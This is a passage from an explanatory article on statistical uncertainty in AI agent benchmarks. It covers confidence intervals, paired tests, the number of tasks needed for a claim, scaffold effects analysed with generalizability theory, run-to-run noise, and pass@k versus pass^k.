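The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulation because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, its intervals were too wide on small sets, though they generally still covered the truth at least as often as the textbook intervals. For a single pass rate, Wilson and Bayesian intervals differ little in practice. The Bayesian approach is more useful in complicated cases, such as when questions come in groups. In simulations with groups of five, Miller's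 clustered intervals also covered the truth too rarely on small sets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the target coverage at every size.

A better method of calculating the confidence interval doesn't make the suite more precise. With 50 tasks and a score of 60%, every sound method gives an interval about 26 points wide.

### Two agents on the same fifty tasks

Most claims compare agents. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 35, so B leads by 10 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

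√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) = 9.5 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 19 points. B's true advantage could be anywhere from −9 to +29 points.

This calculation wastes information, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Suppose the results, task by task, were:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 27 | 3 |
| A fails | 8 | 12 |

A *paired comparison* uses B's score minus A's on each task, which is +1 on the 8 tasks that only B solved, −1 on the 3 that only A solved, and 0 on the other 39. These differences have a variance of 0.214, so the standard error of their average is √(0.214/50), or 6.5 points. The margin of error falls from 19 points to about 13, but the interval still includes zero, running from −3 to +23.

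Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so a suite that happens to be difficult lowers both scores. Miller calls the resulting reduction in variance "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. But pairing requires the results on each task, which publishers often leave out.

With so few tasks separating the agents, an exact test is safer than a bell-curve approximation. *McNemar's test* ignores the 39 tasks on which the agents got the same result. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 11 would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 8 or more heads in 11 tosses is 232/2,048, or 11.3%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large lead by A gives a *p-value* of 0.23, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven in nearly a quarter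 of such comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact test whenever fewer than 25 tasks separate two models.

B is still probably the better agent, and the result doesn't show that the two are equal. A Bayesian calculation that treats the scores as independent gives B about an 85% chance of having the higher true rate, and a simple paired version gives 93%. That is enough reason to choose B for someone who has to pick an agent today and can easily switch later, but claiming in a paper that B is an improvement requires stronger evidence.

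McNemar's exact test also requires a lead of at least six tasks for significance at the 0.05 level, whatever the size of the suite. If B solves five tasks that A fails and A solves none that B fails, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six tasks it is 2/64, or 0.03. On a 50-task suite, six tasks are 12 points, so if the true advantage is only 5 points, every significant result will exaggerate it by a factor of more than two.

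### How many tasks a claim needs

*Power* is the probability that an evaluation will detect a difference that really exists. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed for a chosen power:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(A)/*K*(A) + *σ*²(B)/*K*(B)) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the true difference to be detected, *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% rate of false alarms, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The term *ω*² measures how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task. Each *σ*² is one agent's run-to-run variance, and *K* is its number of runs per task.

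In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that a model's score on each question doesn't vary between runs. Testers can remove this variation for a model that only picks an answer, by using the probability it assigns to each option, but they can't do so for an agent that takes actions over many steps. With one pass-or-fail run per task and the amount of variation Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the same formula gives about 3,900 tasks.

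If the two agents each have one run per task and the comparison is unpaired, the formula simplifies to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *δ*².

Distinguishing an agent that passes 70% of tasks from one that passes 75% requires 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250, tasks for each agent. The table shows other cases. The paired column assumes that the agents get different results on 22% of the tasks, as A and B did.

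| True pass rates | Tasks needed, unpaired | Tasks needed, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 72% | 8,080 | 4,310 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 680 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 165 |
| 70% and 90% | 60 | 35 |

The last row supports Anthropic's advice, since a few dozen tasks are enough to detect a 20-point improvement. But a suite that small rarely detects a difference of a few points. On 50 tasks, McNemar's test would detect a true 5-point advantage in fewer than one comparison in ten.

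Pairing roughly halves the requirement, and repeated runs reduce it further. In a 198-question example from Miller, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Even so, none of the nine agent suites on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard has more than 307 tasks. Extending a suite would also be expensive. At the leaderboard's median cost for software repair, $163 for 50 tasks, running 1,250 tasks would cost about $4,000 per agent, and someone would first have to write and check the new tasks.

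Comparing many agents at once makes the problem worse. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find a difference in about two of them. Picking the best of several versions of one agent also tends to favour a version that got lucky. Statisticians compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each pair. Chandrahas did this for nine language models on MMLU and found that, even with 14,000 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas used unpaired tests, and a paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

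### What papers report

Researchers seldom publish the numbers readers need to make these calculations. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers up to 2024, and most of the benchmarks don't involve agents.

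Agent benchmarks seem to be no better. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, the papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld all gave scores without formal confidence intervals. It attributes this to cost. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving agent benchmarks, gives the same reason for not running more repeats, and its main table has no error bars. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that most papers compute their scores from a single run per task.

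Cost is a good reason for having few runs, but it doesn't explain why a paper leaves out confidence intervals. The standard error of a pass rate can be calculated from the existing runs, and *FlyAOC* itself computes intervals by resampling the genes in its existing results.

Some published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty that matters most because they reflect only repeated runs on the same tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several agent benchmarks with this problem. OpenAI calculates intervals this way in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and warns there that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the same approach. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from that suite, covering 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals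 separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs once Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold.

Messing's best-known number comes from a different kind of evaluation, in which language models act as judges. Messing found that the usual standard errors in these tests were 53% to 70% smaller than they should be, so the correct ones are two to three times as large. (Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the finding as 40% to 60%, which doesn't match the current text of Messing's paper.) The tests covered safety ratings and judgments of political ideology. In the safety data, the choice of judge model was the largest single source of variance, at 44%.

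The figure shouldn't be applied to agents whose work is checked by a script. On MMLU, which has an answer key and no judge, Messing found that the questions account for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%, so the ordinary formula leaves out much less. The warning applies directly to agent suites graded by a model, and adding tasks won't help much there, because a judge's general leniency or strictness doesn't average out over tasks.

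The clearest evidence that published rankings claim too much comes from SWE-bench Verified, which is large for an agent suite. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) tested all 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring entries. Huang counted a pair as settled if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero and the difference was at least 2 points. Five pairs were settled, one depended on how Huang weighted the tasks, and 39 were unresolved. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, every interval included zero.

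Huang's method is strict in two ways. It compares the top ten entries on a mature leaderboard, which are the hardest to separate because their scores are similar. It also gives each of the 12 software projects equal weight, although two have fewer than five tasks, so those few tasks have a large effect on the result. Weighting every task equally would probably separate a few more pairs. But people quote the top of the leaderboard, and 500 tasks can't put it in a reliable order. A 50-task suite has error bars about three times as wide.

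### The reply that the suite is fixed

Some people object that a benchmark has no sampling error, because every agent attempts the same tasks and the score counts how many it solved. This is true of what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which covers only the suite's own tasks.

A standard result from survey sampling, which Qiu applies to benchmarks, shows when the objection is right. If a suite of *n* tasks is a random draw from a finite pool of *N* tasks, and run-to-run variation is ignored, the standard error is approximately

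SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)).

When the suite is the whole pool, the number of tasks in the suite (*n*) equals the number in the pool (*N*), and the sampling error is zero. A score of 60% on 50 tasks from a pool of 500 has a standard error of 6.6 points. If the pool is everything users might ask an agent to do, *N* is practically infinite and the standard error is 6.9 points. People who disagree about whether a suite has sampling error are disagreeing about *N*, which depends on the claim someone makes from the score.

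Some useful claims are only about the tasks in the suite. If an agent's whole job at a company is to perform 40 procedures, its score on those procedures is what the company needs to know. Developers use a regression suite to check whether particular things still work. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task at all, which can be important when the capability is dangerous. For claims like these, the only statistical uncertainty is run-to-run variation.

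The defence fails when someone uses the score to predict anything beyond the suite's own tasks. The claim that agent B is better at customer service is about conversations that haven't happened yet. A decision to buy B relies on the same kind of prediction, as does a paper's conclusion that its new method improves agents. Few people would care about a benchmark whose scores held only for its own tasks. Huang similarly distinguishes a leaderboard score, which is a valid summary of the released tasks, from a claim that one agent is superior, which requires a stated target and a rule for handling uncertainty.

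A more serious objection is that curated tasks aren't a random sample, so the formulas don't strictly apply to them. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their tasks. The true error can be smaller than the formula gives if a suite's designers spread its tasks evenly over the kinds of work that matter. In Qiu's data, 40 tasks spread over eight projects gave slightly steadier scores than 40 random ones. But the true error can also be much larger, because hand-picking can push a score up or down in ways the standard error doesn't include, so the objection is not a defense of small suites. Without a random sample, a pass rate isn't enough to show how well an agent will do the work it will be given, and that connection has to be argued separately.

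## The case that the number of tasks is not the main problem

Adding tasks reduces only the errors that differ from task to task. If testers run every model in one scaffold that suits some models better, a thousand extra tasks will only measure that advantage more precisely. Hardy and colleagues argue that on today's leaderboards this kind of error often limits the reliability of model rankings more than the number of tasks does.

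### When a scaffold changes the order

Changing the scaffold can change every model's score without changing the ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard figures for the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold written for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Claude led by 22 points in both.

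In other cases, changing the scaffold reverses the order of the models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three suites. On 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 and GPT-6 Astra passed 31 in a scaffold called OpenHands. In another, called PI, Claude passed 19 and GPT passed 38. Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error and could easily be luck, but the gap between the models changed by 38 percentage points between the two scaffolds, or about three standard errors.

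Part of the explanation is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. This happened in 34 runs on two of the suites. GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This cut short 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept leaving out part of an editing command.

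### Splitting the differences into parts

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these effects. It treats a score as a sum of contributions from what is being measured and from the conditions of measurement, and estimates how much each contribution varies.

For one suite, Hardy and colleagues start from the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for a given model on a given task in a given scaffold. They write it as an overall average plus six contributions:

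- how easy the task is
- how good the model is
- how good the scaffold is
- how well this model suits this task
- how well this scaffold suits this task
- how well this model suits this scaffold

The last three are *interactions*, effects of a pairing that neither member has alone. The remainder is the variation these contributions don't explain, including run-to-run variation, because almost no combination in the data has more than one run.

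Each contribution has a variance, *V*. If testers run every model on the same *n* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the resulting ranking of models is

*R* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model–task)/*n* + *V*(model–scaffold)/*s* + *V*(remainder)/(*ns*)].

The numerator is the signal, meaning the differences between models that would persist across other tasks and scaffolds. The rest of the denominator is error. *R* ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have after unlimited testing. Task difficulty and general scaffold quality don't appear in the formula because a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model's score equally, which leaves the comparison unchanged, as in the 34-point drops above.

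As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms divided by *n* vanish, leaving

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model–scaffold)/*s*].

Only more scaffolds can shrink the term that remains.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that differences between models make up 3.5% of all variation, model–scaffold pairings 2.0%, model–task pairings 3.3% and the remainder 38.6%. Most of what is left is task difficulty and scaffold quality, which cancel. With 50 tasks and one scaffold,

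*R* = 3.5 / (3.5 + 3.3/50 + 2.0 + 38.6/50) = 0.55.

Unlimited tasks would raise this to 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. Running the same 50 tasks in a second scaffold would raise it to 0.71, so doubling the runs this way helps more than adding any number of new tasks.

### What the leaderboard data show

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 runs from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues built. The runs cover nine suites, 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two. Hardy's team estimated reliability separately for ranking models and for ranking agents. For agents, they counted both the quality of the scaffold and its fit with the model as signal.

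| Suite | Scaffolds | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
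| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on the airline suite. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, nearly the most of any suite here, but it ranks models the least reliably, and more tasks would barely change that.

The paper's variance estimates reproduce the figures for models only when *s* = 1, so those figures seem to describe a ranking made in a single scaffold. Averaging each model's results over two scaffolds would raise the GAIA figure with an unlimited number of tasks from 0.33 to about 0.49.

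Reliability for ranking agents is high even on small suites, reaching 0.935 on AssistantBench's 33 tasks. This is consistent with the wide error bars that Miller and others calculate, because reliability compares the error with the spread of the agents under test, and this leaderboard includes very weak and very strong ones. Fifty tasks can rank such a wide range of agents overall and still fail to separate the top two.

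Hardy and colleagues' estimates for the nine suites combined imply a reliability of about 0.94 for ranking their models in one fixed scaffold on 50 tasks of one kind. If the models' abilities were spread only a quarter as widely, reliability would fall to 0.50, and raising it to 0.91 would take 500 tasks. So for close competitors in a fixed scaffold, the number of tasks is still the main problem. Hardy and colleagues warn that their results depend on which models are competing, and that a cluster of similar models lowers reliability however good the suite is.

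### Many small suites instead of one large one

People often use a leaderboard to judge which model is the best agent in general. That claim extends across kinds of work as well as scaffolds, so a model's special strength on one suite also becomes an error. For *b* suites with *n* tasks each, the formula becomes

*R* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model–suite)/*b* + *V*(model–scaffold)/*s* + *V*(model–suite–scaffold)/(*bs*) + *V*(model–task)/(*bn*) + *V*(remainder)/(*bns*)].

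The new three-way term covers cases where a model works well with a scaffold on one suite but not on another. Li and colleagues found that the best scaffold differed between suites for four of their five models.

From the combined data, Hardy and colleagues' estimates give a variance of about 0.608 for models, 0.270 for model–suite, 0.130 for model–scaffold, 0.303 for the three-way term, 0.774 for model–task and 3.29 for the remainder. Putting these into the formula gives a rough idea of what different designs would achieve:

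| Design | Different tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suite, one scaffold | 50 | 50 | 0.44 |
| One suite, one scaffold | 500 | 500 | 0.46 |
| One suite, two scaffolds | 50 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Five suites, one scaffold | 50 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Nine suites, one scaffold | 126 | 126 | 0.73 |
| Nine suites, one scaffold | 252 | 252 | 0.74 |
| Nine suites, two scaffolds | 126 | 252 | 0.82 |

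Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine suites would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, after allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates.

This is a strong argument for small suites, as long as there are several of them and they test different things. Ten tasks from each of five suites rank models by general ability better than 500 tasks from one suite. But by the same numbers, a single suite of 50 tasks run with a single scaffold is weak evidence of which model is the best agent, and making the suite ten times larger would hardly help.

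The same 50-task design is more reliable for narrower claims. If the question is which model does best on this kind of task, in whatever scaffold people use, the model–suite term counts as signal and reliability rises from 0.44 to about 0.63. If the scaffold is fixed too, reliability is the 0.94 calculated above. A company choosing a model for a product it has already built is in this last position. It doesn't need nine suites, and testing in scaffolds it will never use wouldn't help it choose.

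### The savings, and a check against other benchmarks

Running every task in the nine suites costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues calculate that a balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable and cost $19,000. They also set an illustrative target of a signal variance 2.5 times the error variance, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.71. About 14 tasks per suite would meet that target for $8,144, a saving of 83%.

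To test this, they drew 15 tasks at random from each suite, ranked the models on those, and repeated this 500 times. The rank correlation with the full data averaged 0.93, but the average model moved about four places, and the top model stayed the same in only 83% of the draws. With 30 tasks per suite, the correlation was 0.98 and the top model stayed the same in 99% of the draws, for about 37% of the full cost. As with Ndzomga's subsets, some of the agreement is automatic, because the sampled tasks are also part of the full data.

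Agreement with benchmarks outside the nine is better evidence. Hardy and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking of models with results from four outside benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full SWE-bench Verified, a test of function calling, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Before each comparison, they removed any of the nine suites that overlapped with the outside benchmark. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they do so for only half the pairs. The adjusted ranking averaged 0.79, and a ranking by the suites' plain average score averaged 0.46. These values correspond to ordering about 89% and 73% of pairs the same way.

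Three of the four comparisons include only six or seven models and the fourth includes 20, and all four 95% intervals for the improvement include zero. Combining all 52 results gives 0.63 against 0.43. Only nine of the 54 models appear on all nine suites, so a plain average often compares models that were tested on different suites. Much of the improvement may come from correcting for that.

Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis of breadth on Harbor Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that its makers selected from over 6,000 candidates. They used nine models, four scaffolds, and the 13 source benchmarks that contribute at least three tasks each. Breadth helped there too, but with so few tasks per benchmark, the estimates changed noticeably when they excluded the benchmarks with only three tasks.

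### How much the scaffold matters depends on which scaffolds

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most direct challenge to this argument. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and compared the effects of switching the scaffold or model with the effect of simply rerunning. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also altered 13%, while switching the model altered 26%. On the 445 easier tasks, where they ran four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds were within 5 points.

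Some model–scaffold pairings did show large effects. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. These interactions are a source of variance that would remain even with unlimited tasks. But they seem to be much less common among these scaffolds than the leaderboard data suggest.

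The likely reason is that the leaderboard usually compares a general scaffold with one written for the suite, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature products that do the same job. Hardy and colleagues' ceilings therefore apply to the mix of scaffolds on one leaderboard. A tester who uses only good general-purpose scaffolds may be able to trust a ranking of models considerably more.

Small suites also make scaffold effects hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time, while with 445 tasks they would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, had the same difficulty with 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold. One model ranked first in one scaffold and last in another, but the test for an interaction across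 all the models gave a p-value of 0.07.

### Thin data behind the ceilings

Estimating how models and scaffolds interact requires models that have run in more than one scaffold, and some suites have almost none. USACO has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both, while two models did on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian model whose starting assumptions compensate for some of the missing data. A conventional fit to the same data gives almost no variance between models on AssistantBench and USACO, but they caution that variance estimates from such fits can collapse to zero when data are sparse.

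The resulting intervals are wide. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well the rankings from two different scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. Their estimate is 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). The data are enough to distinguish the best suite from the worst, but not to justify quoting any suite's ceiling to two decimal places.

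*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has much fuller coverage, with nearly every model tested in all four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. Its estimate of reliability for ranking models is still imprecise, at 0.25 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest source of variation, at 59%, which fits the case for breadth. But with so few models, even a nearly complete design can't show how reliable the ranking is.

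Individual suites raise other doubts. One of the three scaffolds for the airline tasks shows the agent worked examples, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that those examples overlap with the test tasks. Some of the apparent scaffold effect may therefore come from leaked answers. SciCode's 0.81 is high, but every model scores below 10% on it, and the log-odds scale magnifies differences near zero. Going from one pass to four on its 65 tasks counts for as much as going from 50% to 81%.

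A broader evaluation isn't necessarily more informative, either. When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, the combined data no longer reached their target range. CORE-Bench Hard separates models better than any other suite, but an Anthropic researcher also found its grader rejecting correct answers. Reliability only measures whether a ranking would repeat, so it can't reveal faults like that.

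Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings because the effects of task difficulty and scaffold quality cancel out only when models are compared with each other. On several suites, the reliability of models' absolute scores stays near zero even as tasks are added, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data can't support a reliable absolute score.

### The rest of the configuration

Scaffolds are only one of the choices a tester makes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five others: how much the agent is told about the task, whether it writes out reasoning and keeps it, how firmly it is told to check its work, how long it has, and which of three sizes of Qwen model it uses. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent usually has to find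 and operate a specialist model to do these tasks.

Information about the task had the largest effect on all three tasks where the specialist model beats the agent's own model. Moving from the least helpful level of information to the most helpful changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs, while changing the size of the model changed it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. This is not very surprising, because the highest level of information is a full recipe for the task, and three models from one family don't represent the whole range of models. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information.

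The choices also interact. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the smallest model's average score and raised the largest model's. Part of the small model's drop came from weak attempts that now had time to finish. Even so, a comparison of two model sizes could come out differently under another time limit, and adding tasks under the same limit wouldn't show this.

Even so, differences among the 432 configurations explained only 39% of the variance in scores among completed runs, or 46% after Wiedmann and colleagues excluded runs that did little better than a trivial answer. The rest was variation between repeated runs of the same configuration on the same task.

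## How much scores change when the same tasks are run again

Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve agent configurations, which combined three models, two scaffolds and two levels of randomness. The suite has 500 tasks, so this made 60,000 task runs. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration, even though nothing changed between its ten repeats. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

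A two-point lead from one run per task can therefore be due to chance, even when both agents attempt the same 500 tasks. Scores on a small suite vary more because each score averages fewer runs. If a 50-task suite had the same mix of steady and erratic results, the standard deviations would be √10 times as large, or 2.2 to 5.7 points.

### Separating the tasks from the runs

The earlier formula from Milletarì and Kundu, which separates run-to-run variation from task-sampling error, has a short derivation.

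Suppose an agent passes task *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. Its pass rate over *N* runs of that task has variance *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)/*N*. Averaging over *n* tasks divides this by *n* again, so the runs contribute *w*/(*nN*), where *w* is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the task population. Even if the evaluator knew every *q*ᵢ exactly, a different draw of tasks would have a different average. If *q* has variance *τ*² across the population, the draw contributes *τ*²/*n*. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

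Var(*p*) = *τ*²/*n* + *w*/(*nN*).

With pass-or-fail scoring, *τ*² and *w* add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the true pass rate, so the simple standard error already accounts for both. But *τ*² and *w* can't be estimated separately from one run per task.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured the split for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran it five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a suite of long professional tasks that gives partial credit. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. (The formula also works for partial credit.) On a suite of 50 such tasks, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

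| Runs per task | Error for the task population | Error for these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 |

Running each of the 50 tasks five times instead of once adds 200 runs but reduces the error by only half a point when the score is used to estimate performance on the wider population of tasks. Running 250 different tasks once each would reduce that error to 2.7 points. For a claim about the 50 tasks alone, the extra runs cut the error by more than half.

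Repeats help more when an agent's results vary more from run to run. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4% over ten runs of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies a *w* of about 0.11, half of the total variance of 0.226. On 50 tasks, five runs instead of one would lower the standard error of this agent's estimated population score from 6.7 points to 5.2. The estimate is rough because ten runs don't measure a standard deviation precisely.

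*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks in which agents design physical devices, mostly optical ones, and receive a score from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted every task three times and averaged 0.316. The 95% interval for that average is 0.305 to 0.326 when only the runs are resampled. It is eight times as wide, from 0.230 to 0.400, when the tasks are resampled too. The narrower interval is probably somewhat too narrow even for those 26 tasks, because resampling only three runs per task understates the variation between runs by nearly a fifth.

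A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with 20 runs per task and the tasks' success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the results as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct method gave 7.3 points.

### Repeats in a comparison of two agents

Extra runs can improve the precision of a paired comparison more than that of a single score, because pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks, so a larger share of the remaining error comes from variation between runs.

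In the earlier example of agents A and B, the paired standard error was 6.5 points. If half of that variance came from random variation between runs, five runs per task would lower the error to 5.1 points, and if nine tenths did, to 3.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also separates noise from runs and noise from tasks, for language models in general, and finds that paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller, especially when the noise from runs is the larger of the two.

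Repeated runs also allow comparisons that use more than pass or fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) counts how many runs of each task succeeded under two conditions and applies the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* to the differences. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines. It therefore counts a change from one success in three to two in three, which a test based only on tasks solved every time would miss.

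### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

An agent's total score can stay almost the same while the list of tasks it passes changes. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent built on GPT-4 attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite six times. It scored between 17.3% and 18.7% each time, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six runs.

Sediqin and colleagues looked for this instability in newer agents. They sorted each result into pass, partial or fail, and counted a task as unstable if the results of five runs were not all in the same category. On 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it ranged from 27% to 42% across five agents. Of the 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 68 were for tasks that the same agent failed in at least one of the five runs.

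Most of the noise comes from a minority of tasks. In the 87-task experiment, the median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five runs, while the standard deviation for unstable tasks averaged 0.350. Repeats of recorded passes tended to score lower and repeats of recorded failures tended to score higher, as expected from regression to the mean. These changes nearly cancelled in the average, so the overall score can be about right even though a single pass is weak evidence that an agent can do a particular task dependably.

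Five runs are also too few to identify every unstable task. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet on the 50 tasks in a separate round of tests, with the same settings as for the 87 tasks, and found 23 unstable tasks. At the rate found in the larger experiment, a random sample of 50 would contain about 13. They stratified the 50 tasks by recorded result, which may explain part of the gap.

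### Pass@k and pass^k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in a suite.

In a hypothetical suite of two tasks, agent A always passes the first and never passes the second, so all of its variation is between tasks. Agent B has a 50% chance of passing each task, so all of its variation is between runs. Both have an expected pass rate of 50%. For A, pass@3 (the chance of passing a task at least once in three runs) and pass^3 (the chance of passing it all three times) also average 50%. For B, pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and pass^3 is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

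Pass@k suits claims about what an agent can do when someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer with reliable tests can. It also suits the question of whether an agent can do something dangerous at all. Pass^k suits claims that an agent will work every time, which is why Yao and colleagues introduced it for customer service. A company whose customers each make one request should use the pass rate to predict how many it will serve correctly, and pass^k to see whether the same request will keep working.

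The measures can be far apart:

| Agent and suite | *k* | All *k* runs pass | One run passes | At least one of *k* passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 13.8% | 19.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 10 | about 36% | – | about 78% |

The last row comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who tested agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The same agent could accurately be reported as scoring 78% or 36%, depending on the measure, so readers need to know which measure a report uses and what *k* is.

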